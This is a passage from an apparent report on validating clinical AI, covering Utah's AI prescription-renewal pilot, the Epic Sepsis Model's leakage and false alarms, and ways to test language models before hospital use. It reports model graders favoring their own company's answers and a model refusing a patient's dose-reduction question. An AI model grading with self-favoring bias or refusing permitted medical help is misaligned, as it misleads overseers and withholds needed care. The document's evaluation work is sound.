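Utah is testing software that acts before a clinician reviews its decision. The state's AI office can temporarily relax state rules for a company, and in January 2026 Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

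Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Conflicting or complicated cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

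The list excludes controlled substances, but its original 192 drugs included apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners of the kind that would have endangered the man with the brain bleed. Under the procedure above, these two drugs need approval at every renewal, even though renewal sounds routine.

The agreement reduces review in three phases. A doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, reviews each one afterward for the next 1,000 patients, and then checks 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first phase, so each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's consent before it can move to the second. That was an improvement, because little could be learned about blood thinners from 250 uneventful renewals of mostly blood pressure pills. But 250 is still a small number, since the true rate of serious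 errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2% even if none occurs in 250 renewals.

The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The software sent the other 28% of requests to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

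At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22. Without prior approval, all of these would go straight to the pharmacy. We don't know how many would have hurt anyone. At about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reported serious incidents. The office rated the known disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most and acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

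The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected. The extra review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody in this process rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved, where any missed errors would be. The doctors also judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about a recent bleed, the reviewing doctor might not find out either. In May, the office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, includes improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

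*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a newer pilot in which Nolla Health's app writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels for adults in Utah, choosing only from preapproved treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. Some rules are stricter in the Utah office's own account, which says that two doctors approve each early prescription and that patients who are pregnant or have severe acne are excluded. Treatment for mild acne is much better suited to lighter review than a blood thinner is, since the worst likely result is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream.

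To advance, a pilot like Nolla's needs at least 95% agreement between doctors and the software, and no case in which the software missed a condition that should have stopped it. Whether Doctronic would pass depends on how agreement is defined, since it has reported both 91% and 97%. The larger problem is that a doctor who approves everything unread produces 100% agreement, so the test for removing review is easiest to pass when the review is nominal. Another state rule, in the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* (2026), requires companies to compare the disagreement between doctors and software with the disagreement between doctors. This helps only a little, because two inattentive doctors will also agree with each other.

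### When should a hospital remove prior review?

Waiting for approval can harm patients too. Someone who runs out of a heart drug on Friday may be in trouble before a doctor signs the renewal on Monday. Utah's Department of Commerce estimates that as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and it argues that automatic renewals would get patients their drugs sooner and free clinicians for harder cases. Doctronic adds that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient at all. If so, automated questions about side effects and other drugs could be a more thorough check than the doctor's signature they replace. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study also spent time on edits that more often harmed the diagnosis than helped it, which is another argument against requiring approval.

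The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent studies of whether the software misses clinically important problems, and it points out that a refill request can be when someone notices a patient getting worse. It also sees the renewals that doctors questioned as a reason for doctors to keep reviewing renewals.

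Both sides are partly right, but agreement rates can't settle the matter, because reviewers who rarely object may be seeing few errors or missing many. Adding known errors to the outputs can show which is happening. If reviewers catch nearly all of these seeded errors and still find almost nothing wrong with the real outputs, reviewing all advice before it is used is probably adding delay for little benefit. Where any harm would be minor and reversible, a hospital can then reasonably review only a selected share of the advice or rely on an audit. If reviewers miss the seeded errors, ending the review would lose little protection, but the model's own error rate would remain unknown. The hospital should then fix the review or stop using the tool.

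It should also decide in advance which events would bring back prior review. In pilots like Nolla's, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses automatic prescribing and returns every case to a doctor. A change to the model or the list of drugs should do the same. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a tool substantially after an institution has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

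## Learning from sepsis and deterioration models that were poorly validated

How much review a model needs depends on how often it is wrong, and a hospital that relies on the vendor for this figure may get one that is too low. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before independent researchers reported that it worked poorly. It is much simpler than a language model, so its failures are easier to analyze.

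### How the Epic Sepsis Model spread

Hospitals had good reason to want a warning system for sepsis, because it is hard to recognize early and delay can be fatal. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and that at least 350,000 adults with it die in the hospital or leave for hospice care.

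Epic built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model adds up weighted entries from the chart and produces a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

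Epic's sepsis model was built into a record system that hospitals already used, and regulation was light. The news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that hospitals using the sepsis model had reported fewer deaths. By 2021, 170 customers had the model, many of them with several hospitals.

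### What the first independent test found

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation. They analyzed the scores from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

The Michigan team first measured how well the score ranked patients, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine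 patients*.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Staff would need eight evaluations to find one sepsis case if they evaluated each patient only after the first alert, and 109 if they did so every time the score crossed the threshold.

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic pointed to this group in its defense, because these are the patients an alert could have helped. But finding them would have taken alerts on 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 for each such patient.

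Epic also objected that Michigan hadn't tuned the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a team that wants to screen broadly, and that doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower a sensitivity that was already 33%. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC.

### Why so few of the alerts were true

The study's rounded figures give the following result for 1,000 admissions.

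| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts (13%) are true. The study's figure is 12% because it uses the unrounded prevalence of 6.6%. About five of the 181 alerts would be for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

The main reason for the false alarms is low prevalence, as on the general wards in the earlier example. Here there are 13 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. Poor sensitivity matters less, because even if the model detected all 70 cases, its 158 false alarms would limit the positive predictive value to 31%. For half of the alerts to be true at the original sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 97.5%.

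### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00 pm, suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and a lactate test. At 2:30 the doctor orders antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raises the patient's score and an alert fires at 2:45. At 5:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation could count this as more than two hours' warning, even though the doctor had already started treatment and learned nothing from the alert.

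This is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain someone's answer to the question it is supposed to predict. The training data encouraged it because Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when the clinician intervened, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model trained this way learns to recognize when a doctor starts to worry. Singh attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

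In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, lactate or blood cultures as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, and scored the model over three periods.

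| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's performance looks respectable in the first row but is no better than chance in the last. Timing explains much of the difference, since in 84.8% of sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

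Leakage explains only part of the fall, because sepsis is also harder to predict earlier, when there is less in the chart and the patient may not look very ill. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's model with a simple one that ignored clinicians' orders. When they removed the later predictions, the simple model fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The harder task may therefore explain more of the drop than leakage does, but either way doctors don't get a useful early warning.

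The test is also rather strict. Doctors order lactate for other reasons, and an alert that arrives after a blood test but before antibiotics could still speed up treatment. Even when the researchers counted everything before the first antibiotics or fluids, however, the AUROC was only 0.55.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in emergency care, using data from 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The model's sensitivity was 14.7% when a case counted as caught only if the sepsis began within six hours after an alert. Clinicians could see the alerts, so some may have ordered treatment because of them, which makes the timing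 harder to interpret.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions, but more than 100 organizations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results.

The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained the model locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

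| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so the worst of the leakage seems to be gone.

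The table shows several reasons for a hospital to be cautious about relying on another hospital's results. A threshold of 37 works at Emory but would catch far fewer cases at Michigan. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, since the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30.1% of cases at Michigan, so the model would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

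False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The true alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which could be useful if the false alarms haven't led staff to ignore the alerts.

The alerts were live during this study and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this effect. A silent trial avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran one at Mass General Brigham in 2024, using a revised model trained on local patients, and reported it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).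 The trial covered 198,494 encounters.

The results depended heavily on how sepsis was defined, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. Sepsis-3, the research definition used to train the model, produced 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition used for federal quality reporting produced 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one used for public health surveillance produced 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

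The mix of patients mattered even more. In the same trial, 68.1% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were plainly not septic, so they were easy to rank below the sick ones. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, which should matter much more to a ward doctor than the 0.89.

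Dutta and colleagues concluded that the revised model lost little accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. That was true for culture and antibiotic orders. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so leakage has not been fully ruled out. No more than half of the alerts were true at any threshold.

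There are also several ways to score a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Lichtner, an intensive care researcher, distinguishes scoring one prediction at a fixed time before onset, scoring each patient's highest prediction, and scoring all predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the last two methods to the same 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts.

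Using only the highest score per patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one, while evaluating predictions hour by hour gave 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method depends on hindsight. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts, but a nurse on the ward can't know in advance when onset will occur. The 0.62 may be low partly because Tufts used the version of the model that had not been trained on Tufts patients. In the four-system study, scoring each prediction over a 12-hour horizon still gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85.

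Tuttle and colleagues also tried muting the model for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for alert fatigue that Wong and colleagues recommend considering. The hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the model with its muting rules switched on.

Even a warning before the formal onset of sepsis may come later than clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The model at Mass General Brigham gave its warning a median of 3.4 hours before that onset. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because sepsis is easier to spot in a tidy case description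 than on a busy ward.

### Scores for general deterioration

Deterioration scores estimate the chance that a ward patient will soon die or need intensive care, whatever the cause. Some are simple enough to add up by hand. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals use widely, gives points for abnormal breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other bedside measurements.

Dana Edelson and colleagues compared six scores in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), using 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A machine learning score called eCART came first, with an AUROC of 0.90. NEWS reached 0.83 and the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI model, reached 0.81. Edelson has a financial interest in eCART, so others need to confirm its lead. For a hospital, the more useful result is that NEWS, which staff can add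 up on paper, slightly outperformed a commercial model. A vendor's model should have to outperform a simple score of this kind on the hospital's own patients, but few validation reports include that comparison.

### Deployments followed by better outcomes

Whether a model helps patients depends on how people respond to it as well as on its accuracy. Even an accurate model won't help if everyone ignores it, while a good response may make a poor model useful.

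The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is the best-known success. Clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as likely sepsis. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

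The study compared two groups of patients who all had alerts, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians probably confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients may do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but charts don't record how busy the nurses were. The study is good evidence that prompt attention to a true alert is associated with survival, but weaker evidence that installing the software saves lives.

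Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, has nurses at a remote center review alerts from its deterioration model instead of sending the raw alerts to ward staff. The model scores patients outside intensive care every hour. When a score crosses the threshold, a nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response team only if the patient seems to need it.

Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) evaluated this system as Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals, one after another. They compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals using the system with patients who would have crossed it at hospitals that didn't have the system yet. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower in relative terms with the system. This is a better comparison than the one for TREWS because it doesn't depend on how clinicians responded to each alert. But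 nobody randomized the patients, and care may have been improving for other reasons. The study also tested the model together with the experienced nurses who read the charts, so we can't separate their effects. I suspect most hospitals would find it much easier to buy the model than to hire the nurses.

TREWS and Kaiser's system have not been tested in randomized trials, but other sepsis alerts have. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomized emergency patients at MetroHealth to care with or without alerts from the original Epic model. The alerts also went to pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, and the pharmacists valued the system most. So a model that ranks patients badly in one hospital can still speed up care in another, at least when a second professional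 is watching for the alert. In Saudi Arabia, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced electronic sepsis screening to 45 wards in random order, using a simple alert rule based on three bedside signs. After adjustment, deaths in the hospital within 90 days fell by 15% in relative terms.

Before-and-after studies are much less convincing. One found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital system turned on Epic's alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that a campaign against sepsis makes staff look for milder cases. For example, a hospital might record 100 severe cases a year, with 20 deaths. If it also records 50 mild cases after the campaign, with one death, mortality drops from 20% to 14% even if the alert saved nobody.

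### Which failures carry over to language models

Leakage also affects language models, and it is harder to remove. Kamran and colleagues could cut off the data at the minute of the first order. A language model reads notes, which may mention a doctor's suspicion only briefly and are often written hours after the events they describe. Dutta and colleagues mention that language models could usefully extract the suspicion of infection for future sepsis models. That would raise the measured accuracy, but part of the gain would come from using the doctor's own opinion as a prediction.

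Leakage matters a great deal for software that gives unprompted diagnoses or warnings, and less when the doctor asks the question. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to use has already recognized the infection, so the answer only has to be right. The base-rate arithmetic also applies to unprompted diagnoses and warnings, however well written, because most of the patients the software checks won't have the problem.

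Easy cases can make a language model look more accurate than it is, as they did with the sepsis score. A tool that drafts replies may do very well on thank-you notes and appointment requests, which make up most of the test, and badly on the few messages that mention new chest pain. Counting errors by statement can also obscure how many summaries contain one. If 1% of the statements in a model's chart summaries are wrong and each summary contains 20 statements, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

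Other lessons transfer poorly to language models. A hospital can raise the threshold of a sepsis score to get fewer false alarms, but free-text advice usually has no threshold to adjust. Retraining on a hospital's own patients probably accounts for some of the revised Epic model's improvement, but most hospitals can't retrain a general language model this way. Epic's customers could also look up the original model's full formula, and Dutta and colleagues could keep one version unchanged for the whole trial. A hospital that uses a vendor's language model may not be able to do either.

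Sepsis scores and language models differ most in how a hospital finds out that the model was wrong. In a silent trial of a sepsis score, the hospital can eventually check whether each patient developed sepsis, even if experts argue about the definition. If a language model recommends a drug, but the doctor never sees the recommendation and doesn't prescribe the drug, the patient's recovery is little evidence of whether the recommendation was good. Clinicians have to judge the advice itself, and they will sometimes disagree.

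## Testing a language model on local cases before use

Clinicians have to judge a language model's advice directly, so a hospital should have them do this before anyone uses the model for care. The hospital writes down the intended use, collects cases from its own patients, defines dangerous answers, runs the cases through the product, grades the results and then holds a silent trial. This takes a lot of work, and a vendor may offer examination scores instead.

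### Why examination scores don't settle the question

MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each describes a patient and offers four answers, one correct. Several current models score above the pass mark, but the information clinicians get from patients and charts is rarely as complete or neutral as the descriptions in these questions.

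Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations in which a second model played the patient. In one version, the patient gave a neutral account. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and emphasized the facts that fitted it, although the conversation still included the contrary facts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing. Across six models, the drop ranged from 7 to 39 percentage points. These models are old and the simulated patients never gave up their belief, so a current model may well lose less accuracy with real patients. Clinicians' notes can be slanted too, as when a triage nurse writes "anxiety" beside a complaint of chest tightness.

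Missing information is a problem for newer models as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A safe answer would admit that something was missing or ask about it. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 answers. One found appropriate caution in 52% and the other in 70%, although the same models did well on MedQA. The cuts were crude, and some shortened messages still contained enough to answer, but the figures were slightly lower (46% and 68%) for the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that the cut had removed important clinical information.

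MedQA is also public, so a model's training data may include the questions and their answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained two models on the public part of their own benchmark. Both models became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the cases the researchers had kept private. A hospital's recent charts are much less likely to be in a model's training data.

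A licensing examination written for American doctors would not reveal some of the errors a language model makes in local use. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool misread "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which was a mistake at Nairobi's altitude, and sometimes suggested tests and drugs that the clinics didn't have.

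Safety benchmarks are more useful than examinations. Wu and colleagues based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and used them to test 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. Following a product's advice as a complete plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the product, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Every model scored lower when physicians changed details that should have made no difference to the advice. Such results can help a hospital decide which products to test, but they can't replace testing on local cases, because the researchers chose cases with enough detail and added clarifying information where it was missing.

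### Stating the use and collecting cases

The statement of use should specify who asks, about which patients, what the software reads and who acts on the answer. An example is "The model suggests an antibiotic for adults with a suspected bladder infection, using the visit note, drug list and latest kidney test, and the prescriber approves it." If this use excludes pregnant patients, the test should include a few to check whether the software declines to advise on them.

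The clinic then takes every eligible case from a fixed date until it has enough. People who pick cases by hand tend to choose interesting or well-documented ones and leave out those with unclear notes. Each chart must include only what was recorded before the clinician would have asked for advice. Otherwise the model may read the doctor's eventual diagnosis, the kind of leakage that made the sepsis models look better than they were.

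Consecutive cases will include few of the rare patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026) warns that good overall accuracy can hide failures in a narrow group. The clinic therefore needs a second set of perhaps 30 cases, drawn from patients with severe allergies, interacting drugs or kidney function just below the cutoff for a drug. It should report these results separately, because including them would distort the estimate of how often the advice is wrong in ordinary cases.

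It should also read the worst answers one by one. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, all from the company John Snow Labs, tested 11 models on 690 difficult scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

### Defining dangerous answers, including omissions

Before anyone sees the model's answers, two or three clinicians should write down what a safe answer to each case must include, which alternatives are acceptable and what would be dangerous. If they do this afterward, they can easily mistake a fluent answer for one that is good enough. For a woman with a bladder infection and poor kidney function, a safe answer would have to include advice to return if she develops a fever, two drugs might be acceptable under the local guideline, and recommending nitrofurantoin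 might be dangerous.

With this list, graders can score omissions. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harmful recommendation. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a grader who only looked for wrong sentences would have missed most of those errors.

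The strict scoring, however, often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor might add anyway. A hospital can avoid counting such omissions by listing only actions whose absence would change the patient's care. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used six to eight critical actions per case and scored omissions separately from wrong statements.

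Gringras also found that a scoring rule can hide omissions from everyone who applies it. Under one such rule, a refusal that directed the patient to usable help could score no more than 1 on a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4. A model grader using the rule found no omission harm in 477 of 551 answers that a more detailed evaluation had marked as harmful. Two physicians graded 100 answers by the same rule and agreed with the model grader about as well as with each other, so high agreement between graders does not protect against a bad rule. A model also did the detailed evaluation, so some of the 477 may not have been real omissions. The clinicians should try their definitions on 10 or 20 practice answers and check whether any answer that worries them gets a good score.

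### Running the product that clinicians will use

The test has to use the same model version, prompt, settings and reference sources as the live product. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved general models but made the specialized clinical tools worse. They also tested products by hand on some of the cases, and the products scored lower than through automated access. The different timing of the two tests may explain part of the gap, but a vendor's automated results may still overstate how well the product works for a doctor using it on screen.

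The test questions should also be in the clinician's own words. In one of Gringras's scenarios, a patient has ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers, but it gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the same problem. A test that uses patients' questions could therefore be misleading about a tool for doctors, and vice versa.

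Each case needs several runs because the answers vary. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a case one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 33% chance. The clinic should report both the share of runs that were dangerous and the share of cases with at least one dangerous run. Average accuracy won't reveal this variation, because a case that goes from right to wrong can cancel out one that goes from wrong to right. It barely changed between the three runs by Zuo and colleagues, but the answers to individual cases may still have changed. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did not reliably protect the models from slanted accounts and can make a wrong answer more consistent.

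### Grading blind and checking the graders

Graders should not know which answers came from the model. The clinic can mix in answers written by its own clinicians in the same format. Grading these also shows how often the clinicians are wrong. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* describes a similar arrangement, in which physicians rated answers from three models and one human researcher without knowing the source.

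Even trained graders differ. Agweyu and colleagues selected 30 Kenyan physicians to grade AI Consult. Each first scored 30 practice cases for which four other physicians had agreed on the answers, and a second grader independently checked 10% of the real cases. But of the 37 answers classed as major safety concerns, one grader had classed 10. With numbers this small, one strict or lenient person can change the conclusion, so at least two clinicians should grade every answer that either of them considers dangerous.

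Many hospitals will want a second model to do the grading because it is much cheaper, but the evidence on how well models grade is mixed. Wu and colleagues compared their model grader with three physicians using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The grader's kappa with the physicians was 0.804, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.784. But in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that model graders were close to guessing at separating complete answers from incomplete ones (AUROC 0.49 to 0.66). When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

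The two studies used different models, but the grading task probably explains much of the difference in their results. The grader in the first study matched an answer against a list that physicians had already rated. In most of the second study's tests, the graders had to identify what was missing on their own. A hospital should therefore have clinicians write the list and use the model only to check answers against it.

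Local testing also has to check how often the model grader agrees with physicians when they judge a criterion "not met", because mistakes matter most there. *MAM-AI* (2026), about a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five model graders with physicians on 6,853 judgments. The physicians considered 77% of the criteria met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time and never find a problem.

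Language models are often lenient graders. In Afrasyab's sample, the four model graders approved 66% to 84% of the answers, compared with 52% for the stricter clinician, and they tended to favor answers from their own company's model. Feier and colleagues found that automated scoring gave too much credit to answers that sounded empathetic but left out a safety step. Using a grader from a different company may reduce the favoritism, but only clinicians can reliably catch the missing safety steps.

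The hospital should check the grader on different cases from the ones it uses for the final result. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 cases to calibrate their grader against physicians and kept 190 for the evaluation. Clinicians should then read every answer that the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes.

### The silent trial

Old cases can't show whether the product works with live data, so the hospital should then run a silent trial with a fixed version. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what this stage can measure, including missing data, delays and the number of alerts. For example, a kidney test result that was always in the old charts may arrive an hour after the model needs it.

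Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran such a trial for six months on 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Its model predicted how long each child would stay, so the hospital could later compare each prediction with the actual stay. Clinicians who grade a language model's stored advice should read a random sample as well as the cases where the advice differed from what the doctor did, because the model and the doctor may agree and both be wrong.

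A silent trial suits software that runs automatically when someone opens a chart or writes a note. It is harder with a chatbot, which produces nothing until someone types a question. The hospital can ask clinicians to write down the questions they would have asked during the day, then run them through the chatbot after the clinicians have made their decisions.

Someone also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals a real danger, such as a severe allergy the doctor has overlooked. A clinician outside the treating team could read the most urgent outputs each day and call the ward when necessary. The hospital should record each call, because that patient's care is no longer independent of the model.

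Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down which results would stop the project. For a product that passes, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited launch with close monitoring and stopping criteria set beforehand.

### How much a clean test proves

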